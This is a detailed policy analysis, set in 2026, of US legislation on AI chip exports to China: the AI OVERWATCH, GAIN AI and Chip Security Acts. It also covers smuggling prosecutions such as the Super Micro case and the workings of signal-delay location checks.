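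The Senate bill's sponsors were deliberately balanced, with three Republicans and three Democrats. Its supporters gave the two parties different reasons to vote for it. Banks said in July that he was leading the bill "to reinforce President Trump's policy", while Warren wanted a law because she did not trust the President to hold to any policy in talks with Beijing. Both reasons fit an 18-month ban on Blackwell chips, since Trump had not approved those chips for China.

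Banks got the bill into a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill in July, but Democrats voted against opening debate because of the Iran war and the defence bill's cost. The House passed its own defence bill a week later. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes a largely party-line vote. That vote was on military spending as a whole, so it gives little evidence of how much support chip controls have. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the negotiated text draws on the House's bill and the one the committee approved in June. The full Senate had not passed a version, so the chip measures depended on agreement among senior members.

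Nvidia and AMD tried to prevent that agreement. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the measures. Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, would not take part in the negotiations. Lobbying the administration had worked in 2025, when the White House backed Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. This time the administration had taken no public position by mid-July, although the three measures had been in Congress for months.

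Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Members of both parties asked whether he had knowingly helped advanced chips reach China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). They also asked whether his affair with the former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence had threatened national security. Huang denied sharing sensitive information, and the House Intelligence Committee arranged to question him in private on 10 December.

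The Business Times says criticism of Huang pushed lawmakers to support the package. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, approved the three measures before the hearing began, so the hearing can't have persuaded him, but the revelations that led to it may well have.

The Megaspeed case is a poor argument for the AI OVERWATCH Act, because the bill mainly concerns buyers who are openly Chinese, and the chips in that case allegedly went to a Singapore company and then to China. The tracking rules in the Chip Security Act address such cases more directly.

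As of 8 December, the House had not yet voted on the negotiated text, and the Senate would also have to pass it. The President would then have to accept or reject the whole defence bill, including the chip measures. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto within days.

### The case for a statute

Supporters mainly want rules that an administration cannot reverse as quickly as it reversed its policy on the H20. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the think tank FDD, endorsed S. 4456 and said it would write into law a ban on exporting the most capable chips to adversaries. Under such a law, Chinese companies deciding whether to wait for American chips or invest in local ones would also know what rules to expect.

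This argument was strong for the April bill but is weaker for the defence bill. The defence bill's ban would last eighteen months, which is about as long as BIS has ever left its own performance limits unchanged. It would bind Trump for most of his remaining term but would not bind his successor. It could still matter a great deal if AI advances as fast over those months as many of the sponsors expect. The licence requirement and the ban on general licences are likely to last longer, because Banks's summary gives no end date for either.

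Disclosure is the better argument for involving Congress. Months after BIS had approved H200 sales, it came to light that the two middlemen in Nvidia's applications had empty offices. If the committees had received the files 30 days before approval, a staff member could have looked up the addresses and asked BIS about them. Perhaps no one would have checked, but BIS would have known that someone might.

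Advance notice also makes it harder for an administration to trade a licence for something unrelated. Officials could still do it, but they would first have to tell members of Congress, who might object, the quantity, the buyer and the conditions.

### The case for leaving it to the President

The main objection is that a statute would remove a concession the President could offer in negotiations. Under a law like S. 4456, the President could not offer Beijing the strongest AI chips in a deal like the one over rare earth magnets in 2025, even if American factories badly needed the magnets. Sacks's complaint about the President's authority falls under this objection.

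Supporters of the bill want to stop the president from trading chip access for concessions, so the disagreement is about whether such deals are good for the United States. The ban could also help a president who wants a deal. Trump could tell Beijing that he has no power to allow sales of Blackwell chips, and offer something else instead. That would work only if China believed him, and a ban that expires in mid-2028 gives China a reason to wait.

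Industry's objections are more practical. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) called on Congress to keep measures that would harm the AI chip industry out of the defence bill. Both original bills cancel existing licences, and this provision best supports the complaint. A chipmaker has to order production from TSMC months ahead, and it can't do so with confidence if its licence may be cancelled before the chips are ready. Foreign customers with no connection to China might also conclude that they can't rely on American approval. Congress could meet much of this objection by letting existing licences run until they expire and applying the new rules only to later ones.

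Discretion also lets the government tighten controls quickly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, and required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It did this with a single interim rule, when Congress had already spent eleven months on the AI OVERWATCH Act. Under the bill, BIS could still add controls of its own, because the bill would mostly restrict its freedom to loosen them.

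Notice to Congress could also turn each licence into a political contest. Members could use the 30 days to extract favours, as they used the sale of F-16s to Turkey to press Turkey on several other disputes, including Sweden's entry into NATO. A leak could reveal to AMD what Nvidia planned to sell and to whom. But politics already affects chip licences. The President took a share of the proceeds from H20 sales, and the head of BIS reportedly told companies to call him if they wanted a licence. Letting two committees read the file would involve more politicians, but at least some of them would have no stake in the sale.

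## Giving American buyers first call on chips

The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) was a stricter forerunner of the supply certification in the AI OVERWATCH Act. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, who later introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed it in 2025. A chipmaker could have obtained a licence for China only after it had offered the chips to American buyers and had no American customers waiting. Congress dropped the bill in December 2025, but its premise that a chip sold to China is one fewer for an American company still underlies the rules for H200 sales and the 2026 defence bill.

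### What a seller would have had to certify

The most detailed version is the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 3150, which six senators introduced that November. It would have required a licence for data-centre chips above the same limits that define a covered chip in the AI OVERWATCH Act. It used the same tests of a buyer's location, headquarters and parent company, but applied them to a longer list of countries that included all of Country Group D:5.

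The seller would have had to certify four things in each application:

- **First refusal:** it had announced the chips publicly, given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for them, and put those who asked ahead of the foreign buyer.
- **Backlog:** it had no overdue American orders for the chip, or for a comparable one that relied on a similar production process or supply.
- **Future supply:** it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or cutting critical production capacity for American buyers, within 12 months.
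- **Price:** it was not offering foreigners better prices or terms than Americans.

BIS would have had to refuse any application without these certifications. With them, an application would still have gone through the usual security review.

The Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), Banks and Warren's first draft, was harsher. This amendment of 2 September 2025 would have made sellers publish the price and quantity of each proposed sale, and BIS would have set up a website where Americans could bid for the chips. The November bill protected customer names, prices and delivery dates. This answered an obvious commercial objection, but American buyers would have had to respond without knowing the price. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a draft by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, dealt with this better. It would have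 required an American buyer to accept the terms on which the seller was offering the chips.

### An order of 10,000 chips

Suppose Nvidia has agreed to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. Under S. 3150 the sale would go roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia publishes a notice that the chips are available, without naming the Chinese buyer.
2. Within 15 business days, an American cloud company asks for 3,000 chips and a university asks for 500.
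3. Each has another 15 business days from its request to take "material steps" towards buying. The cloud company signs a contract, but the university can't find the money.
4. Nvidia sells 3,000 chips to the cloud company and applies for a licence to send the other 7,000 to China. Rules that BIS would have had to write would cover what happens to the university's 500.
5. BIS checks the certifications and reviews the application as it would any other.

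The first three steps take up to six weeks. If American buyers had asked for more than 10,000 chips, Nvidia could have chosen which of them to supply, because the bill barred officials from making that choice.

The backlog test could have done far more to stop a sale than the first-refusal procedure, which gave the bill its slogan. The bill defined a backlog as "a request" from an American that the seller had not filled, or would not be able to fill, within a normal delivery time. One overdue order for a single server would have counted. Because the H200 and Blackwell chips share much of their supply chain, that order could have been for Blackwells. Nvidia would then have been unable to certify that it had no backlog, and BIS would have had to refuse a licence for all 7,000 chips.

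The definition also had two weaknesses. First, an order counted as overdue only if it took longer than the "commercially standard" lead time, which grows in a general shortage. If every customer waited a year for chips, a one-year wait would be standard and would not count as overdue. Second, an American buyer had to have placed the order with the company applying for the licence. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Foxconn in Taiwan, so a late delivery to Foxconn might not have counted, even if the finished servers were for a data centre in Virginia.

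### How the bill was dropped

The amendment was partly a response to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. By late September 2025 it was in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, and the White House adviser David Sacks was urging Republican senators to remove it. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that the administration thought the amendment would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China and with a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips.

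The Senate passed a defence bill that included the measure, but the House version had nothing similar, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. By 20 November, White House officials were urging members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Negotiators had left the measure out by the time Nvidia's Jensen Huang visited the Capitol on 3 December. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

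Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill, while Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that Amazon also supported the bill, which would have preserved both companies' access to hardware over Chinese rivals. The November version gave them another reason to favour it, because it introduced the trusted-company exemption that the AI OVERWATCH Act later copied.

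Critics outside the industry objected that the bill used a security law for a commercial purpose. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that it would restrict even chips that posed no threat to national security. That criticism is fair, and the bill's approach is also a problem for those who want strict controls. Its certifications depended on American demand rather than a chip's military value, so they would have been hardest to make in a shortage and easy in a glut. In a glut, only the ordinary licence review could have kept Nvidia's best products from China. The September draft dealt with this by declaring that Commerce should refuse licences for the most powerful chips, including any with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but the November bill left that declaration out.

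### Two weaker forms of the same idea

Six weeks after Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security included supply conditions in its January 2026 rule on H200 sales. These conditions apply to the seller, as the GAIN AI Act's would have. The AI OVERWATCH Act would instead require the government to certify to Congress that a licence would not harm American supply.

| | GAIN AI Act (S. 3150) | January 2026 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) |
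|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | The seller, to BIS | The seller, to BIS | BIS, to two committees of Congress |
| American orders | None overdue for this chip or a comparable one | Exports will not delay existing or new orders for any of the seller's advanced chips | No harm to the availability of covered chips |
| Production | No foreseeable cut in critical capacity for 12 months | No diversion of foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users | No harm to the availability of main components, such as high-bandwidth memory |
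| Limit on quantity | None | Half the computing power of that model shipped to American customers | None |
| Notice to American buyers | Public, for 15 business days | None | None |
| Without the certification | BIS must refuse | Presumption of denial | BIS may not issue the licence |

On paper the January rule is about as strict as the GAIN AI Act, and in one respect it is broader, because it protects orders for any of the seller's advanced chips, not just comparable ones. But the exporter promises only not to fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay an American one, so it can get a licence while Americans are waiting, as long as it holds the chips back. BIS also has little chance of learning that the exporter has broken this promise. A public notice would alert customers whose chips are late, who are best placed to contradict Nvidia, but under the January rule they don't know that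 anyone has applied.

The rule's limit on quantity is easier to check but is a weak test of scarcity. It counts all American shipments since a model went on sale, so Nvidia can use H200s that Americans bought in 2024 to justify exports in 2026. If the companies met this condition for the 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips that BIS had approved by May, American customers must have received at least 1.76 million of the two models. At least 300,000 of the approved chips were AMD's, so AMD would have had to ship at least 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers. AMD doesn't publish unit sales, so outsiders can't tell whether it sold that many.

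The April Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act is the strictest on memory. It names high-bandwidth memory, which the January rule's supply conditions don't mention. Banks's summary of the version for the defence bill mentions American supply and the world's chipmaking capacity, but not memory. If the final wording also leaves memory out, officials could approve a sale without considering one of the scarcest parts of the chip.

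### Whether a chip for China is one fewer for an American buyer

The September amendment included a finding that demand for advanced chips "far exceeds the supply" and that making chips for embargoed countries takes up production capacity that would otherwise serve Americans. According to TTNews, Nvidia replied that the bill was unnecessary because it would not deprive American customers of chips. In December 2025 the company said that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply the United States.

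There is plenty of evidence of a shortage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* noted that Blackwell chips were booked about 12 months ahead in late 2024. A year later, while Nvidia was lobbying against the bill, it told investors that cloud providers had sold out of its chips and that customers were fully using even the older generations. Micron, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, said in December 2025 that it had already agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 output. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that capacity for AI chips was very tight and that a new factory takes two to three years to build.

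During a shortage, Nvidia's claim is hard to believe for chips it has yet to make. An H200 has one large die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while a B200 has two dies of about the same size and eight stacks of the same memory. TSMC makes the dies for both on closely related production lines. If die production is the bottleneck, making 10,000 H200s for China means about 5,000 fewer B200s for American buyers. If memory is the bottleneck, it means about 7,500 fewer. In either case Americans lose more computing power than China gains, because even 5,000 B200s have a combined TPP of 180 million, compared with 158 million for 10,000 H200s.

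Advanced packaging, the step that joins the dies to the memory, complicates this exchange. TSMC packages the H200 with an older version of the process it uses for Blackwell. Huang said in January 2025 that Nvidia would convert the older capacity to the newer type, so packaging lines can be switched, though it takes time. Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, use a newer TSMC process and a newer kind of memory, so an H200 made in late 2026 competes less directly for production capacity with the chips the largest American buyers want most.

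Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock and that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026. BIS approved no more than about 580,000 H200s, since at least 300,000 of the chips it approved were AMD's. Nvidia could have supplied all of these from a stock of that size, without ordering more wafers from TSMC, but it could not have filled all the Chinese orders. The caps BIS put on each buyer therefore probably did more to protect American supply than the certifications did.

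Selling from stock still deprives an American buyer if one wants the chip, but sometimes hardly any do, as with the H20. When the government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had committed to buy. It later found a customer outside China for only about $650 million worth. The H200 is much more capable, and American universities and start-ups might well want it at the right price. It is harder to judge whether the largest buyers would. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because the company lacked powered buildings to put them in, though Microsoft was backing the GAIN AI Act at the time.

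Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* drew a similar lesson and argued that policy should concentrate on clean energy for data centres and on attracting engineers. More electricity would help Microsoft use the chips it has. But it would also increase demand for new chips, so it would not settle who should get them while memory and production lines are in short supply.

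Sales to China have probably had little effect on American buyers so far, because China took few of the chips that BIS approved. The sales that would hurt American buyers are large Chinese orders for chips not yet made, but the GAIN AI Act treated these orders much like sales of chips already in stock.

A better law would keep the public notice but drop the rule that one late order blocks all exports. If Nvidia is right that no American buyer would go without chips, nobody will answer the notice, and it will delay the sale by three weeks. Rivals might place orders just to obstruct a sale, but the November bill already required BIS to write rules for requests made in bad faith, and requiring a deposit would deter most of these orders.

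## Checking where chips go after they are sold

Once chips have shipped, BIS relies mostly on the seller and the buyer to report whether they are complying with the licence. Its officials visit only some of the sites that receive controlled goods, and prosecutors often bring charges a year or more after the chips have gone. The Chip Security Act, part of the negotiated defence bill of 8 December 2026, is meant to reveal missing chips sooner.

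### How the present checks work

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an official visits the proposed buyer before BIS decides on the application, to see whether the company exists and could plausibly use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits after delivery to check that the goods are there, typically by comparing serial numbers with the shipping papers. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen officers abroad to do this work for every kind of controlled export.

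In China, the Commerce Ministry has to agree to each visit. Since October 2022, BIS's policy has been to put a Chinese company on a watch list if Beijing delays a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60. This gives the company a reason to lobby its own government to allow the check, but the check may still not happen.

Exporters do most of the checking. They must keep records of each export for five years and send BIS any reports the licence requires. A seller breaks the law if it ships a chip knowing, or aware of a high probability, that the chip is going to a forbidden buyer. BIS therefore publishes lists of warning signs. One sign in its May 2025 guidance is that a data centre cannot show it has the power and cooling for the servers it has ordered.

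The same duties apply to distributors and server makers, through which Nvidia sells many of its chips. Nvidia may never deal directly with the company that uses the chips. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's own due diligence.

### The Super Micro case

The largest criminal case so far involves people who allegedly got around each of these checks. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a South-East Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5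 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be their end user.

Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips.

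As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for its servers. They also allegedly set out thousands of non-working replica servers for inspectors to count.

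Some of these replicas were ready again when the Commerce Department came for a post-shipment verification in December 2025. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, then attaching them to the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men's alleged conduct broke its rules.

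An inspector who counts boxes and reads stickers can't tell a good replica from a real server. Switching on a few randomly chosen servers and reading the serial numbers stored in their chips would have quickly exposed the replicas. This would take more time and a technically trained inspector, but that seems justified for an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What prosecutors allege about Megaspeed

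On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Sam Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, as a defendant in the Super Micro case. They also added the case's first allegations about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that Shao, Liaw and Chang conspired to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

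Gulf News reported that, according to the indictment, Megaspeed presents itself as an ordinary cloud provider but also helps divert Nvidia technology to China. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Prosecutors say one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). In July 2025 Liaw allegedly texted Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 2,048 chips.

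No court has ruled on any of this, and the indictment does not charge Megaspeed. The company denies wrongdoing, calls itself a "legitimate and lawful business" and says it is investigating internally. Jensen Huang told lawmakers in December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, though he promised to look further. Sun's guilty plea is the only conviction in the case, and it came two months before prosecutors made their claims about Megaspeed. Gulf News reported that Shao is believed to be in China, so a court may never test the evidence against him.

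The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list in June 2025. A private blacklist like this works only against a buyer that orders in its own name. If the indictment is right, Megaspeed could get servers from a manufacturer through companies that were not on the list.

### Front companies in the United States

Several other cases are simpler. A small American company buys the chips in the United States and exports them under false papers. Hao Global, a Texas company owned by Alan Hao Hsu, had "virtually no assets or resources", a prosecutor said in KEDT (2025). Yet it received more than $50 million in transfers that investigators traced to China. The Wire China found in court documents that Hsu had ordered 2,400 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for $55.6 million, and had paid the $1.5 million deposit two days after another company wired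 him that amount.

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling on 10 October 2025, according to the Department of Justice. They had exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million, which would be about 6,900 chips at the Lenovo price. The prosecutor called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) wrote that the same investigation led to charges against two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong.

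The alleged front in Florida, Janford Realtor, never handled a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The largest of these cases by value concerns Greg Lui, whom CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) identifies as the operator of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company. Prosecutors say he sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026). In a smaller case, three men allegedly tried to buy chips from a Californian hardware company, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

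| Defendants | Quantity | Route to China | Latest known status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including failed attempts | Bought in the United States and exported under false papers | Pleaded guilty |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen (Florida) | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Charged in November 2025 |
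| Liaw, Chang, Sun and Shao | $2.5 billion of servers bought, of which at least $510 million went to China in spring 2025 | Taiwan and South-East Asia | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, two not in custody |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Chips worth millions of dollars, sought but not necessarily obtained | Thailand | Charged in March 2026 |
| Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested in October 2026 |

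Prosecution is slow compared with the life of a chip. Lui allegedly shipped his servers in 2023 and 2024, but the FBI and its partners didn't arrest him until October 2026, after Nvidia had brought out a new generation of chips. A long sentence may deter other smugglers, but it doesn't recover the hardware. The Florida case shows the value of acting early, because investigators stopped the last two of the four shipments.

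American prosecutors also depend on other governments, whose laws may treat the offence differently. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth about $390 million. They were accused of lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers, since breaking American export rules is not in itself a crime in Singapore.

Some Chinese-owned companies can get advanced chips without smuggling them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) described a CBS News investigation into such companies in the United States, some of which had leased or sold their chips on to companies in South-East Asia. Buying the chips for use in the United States needs no export licence, so BIS may not learn of them until they leave the country, if at all.

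### How many chips smugglers have moved

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling comes from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because Grunewald and Fist relied heavily on press reports of individual smuggling operations and had to assume how many others went unreported.

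The Financial Times, using a narrower method, reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. It drew on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. The newspaper found racks of eight B200s on sale for nearly $490,000, or about $61,000 a chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 chips.

The court cases suggest that the newspaper's estimate was too low. It covered three months from April 2025, and prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants alone diverted $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks of that period. Unless that one network accounted for half the trade, the total was larger than the newspaper found.

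Adding up the cases gives a rough minimum. The $510 million, Hsu's $160 million and Lui's $300 million make $970 million. That is between 16,000 chips, at the Chinese market price of $61,000 each, and 42,000, at the $23,000 that Hsu agreed with Lenovo. Some of those chips never arrived, and most of the allegations remain unproven, but these are only the cases that investigators found.

Nvidia has been sceptical of such figures. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, a claim that could no longer be defended once Hsu pleaded guilty. The company also argues that building a data centre from smuggled parts makes little sense, because it provides repairs and support only for authorised products. This probably puts off some buyers, but the prices in the Financial Times report suggest that others were willing to pay well above the American price and do without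 support.

If the median estimate for 2024 is about right, smugglers delivered about 140,000 chips that year, more than the roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia seems to have sold to China legally in its latest quarter. In that case, smuggling deserves at least as much attention as the terms of H200 licences.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The details below come from the version of the act that Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered to the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026. That version gives the fullest account of how the act would work, but the final law could differ.

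The act would tell the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that go abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to China or another country under a US arms embargo. It could take any of these forms:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
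- location checks over the internet, using the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return
- another method that Commerce considers good enough.

The requirement covers data-centre chips and computers under ECCN 3A090 and 4A090, and similar products classified separately because of their encryption features. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary processors and network switches. It applies to companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, but not to those that only manufacture them, such as TSMC. Commerce would decide which other businesses have duties, and could demand information from anyone who sells, distributes or guards the chips.

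If the act became law in mid-December 2026, the timetable would be as follows:

| Time after enactment | Commerce's duty |
|---|---|
| 210 days (July 2027) | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days (September 2027) | Publish proposed rules |
| One year (December 2027) | Publish final rules and begin requiring the mechanisms |
| Two years (December 2028), then yearly for three years | Assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed, for example against tampering |

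The original bill in the U.S. Congress, from May 2025, was much stricter and would have required every covered chip to have location verification within 180 days. Huizenga's text allows twice as long and makes location verification one option among several. It also requires mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's own recommendations, so Commerce could limit the requirements by recommending little.

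The act would let Commerce decide whether to impose a reporting duty. The final rule "may include" a requirement to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there are signs of tampering. The owner would first get reasonable time to check and repair the mechanism.

Commerce may keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. This power has had less attention, but it is useful because investigators could compare different sellers' claims and notice, for instance, that one warehouse supposedly holds more servers than it has room for.

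In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. The objection is sound, and the Super Micro indictment supports it, since people who know when an inspector will come have time to unpack the replicas. Nothing in the bill prevents Commerce from fixing this with rules that require inspections at short notice.

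### Locating a chip by signal delay

The location check in the bill relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It would work roughly like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and measures how long it took.

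Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal travels there and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away. A 10-millisecond reply fits that claim. It also rules out mainland China, because even the southern tip of Hainan island is some 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Radio and satellite links can carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply from 1,000 km to 1,500 km, still too short to reach China.

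The same reply to a server in Hanoi would prove much less, because the Chinese city of Nanning is only about 320 km away. To rule out Nanning, the reply would have to arrive within about 3 milliseconds, which is realistic only for a chip in or near Hanoi. The method therefore suits Malaysia and Singapore better than northern Vietnam, unless there are servers close to each data centre. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

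A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive early. The main way to fake a nearby location is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device close to the server, so the check's security depends on how well the hardware protects the key.

A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because a busy network can cause the same delay. A chip that doesn't reply might be in Shenzhen, or it might be an unplugged spare in Johor. One chip going silent means little, but if 2,000 from the same order stop replying in the same week, someone should visit the building. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have replied.

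The check does not show who is using the chip, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur that a Chinese company rents over the internet would pass.

### The objections from industry

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the report.

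Nvidia's software supports Foster's position. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip is in, partly by measuring the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The basic method is therefore feasible for honest customers, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a determined smuggler with physical access to the chip.

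Nvidia's more serious objection is that any extra software that communicates with the outside gives hackers another target, and a mistake in it could affect data centres around the world at once. The company has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches and similar mechanisms.

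Huizenga's version of the bill says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, or any mechanism that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity. It doesn't forbid Commerce to use other powers to require such features, or a chipmaker to add them voluntarily. Still, a signed reply to a random number reveals nothing about the work a chip is doing, and Commerce would have to prioritize privacy and security in any later upgrade.

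Customer distrust is harder to solve with engineering. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, although US law required no tracking at the time. Supporters of the bill can fairly say that Beijing will make this accusation whether or not the bill passes. But a bank in Brazil may also dislike having its computers tracked by a system that Washington ordered, especially if a Chinese supplier promises chips without one. Letting customers inspect the software and letting a local company run the servers would both help.

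The cost is uncertain, because Commerce would estimate it only after the act passed. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* argues that the technology already exists, though GeoComply sells location checks and would stand to gain. Software checks should cost far less per chip than sending auditors, and Commerce could reserve audits for riskier buyers. If foreign chips without tracking became a serious competitive threat, Commerce could waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

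The act's omissions are a larger problem for stopping smuggling. It doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, where Hao Global placed its order with Lenovo. Such a company would have to add a tracking mechanism before exporting the chips, but a smuggler who is already hiding the export from BIS will not do so. The act also wouldn't cover chips already abroad unless someone reexported or transferred them. Without a kill switch, a chip that stops replying keeps working, so the penalty falls on the buyer in the seller's records, which may be a shell company with nothing to lose.

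Nvidia could close much of the first gap by turning on location checks in all its data-centre chips before sale, wherever the buyer is. American customers who don't plan to export anything would probably object, and the bill does not instruct Commerce to overrule them. As an easier step, sellers could treat a large order from an unknown American company as they should treat one from Malaysia, and ask to see the data centre before delivering the servers.

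## Controlling the use of chips through the cloud

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can use them without receiving them. The provider still owns and runs the machines, and the company sends in data over the internet and gets back results or a trained model. Until November 2026, this arrangement usually kept the deal outside US export law.

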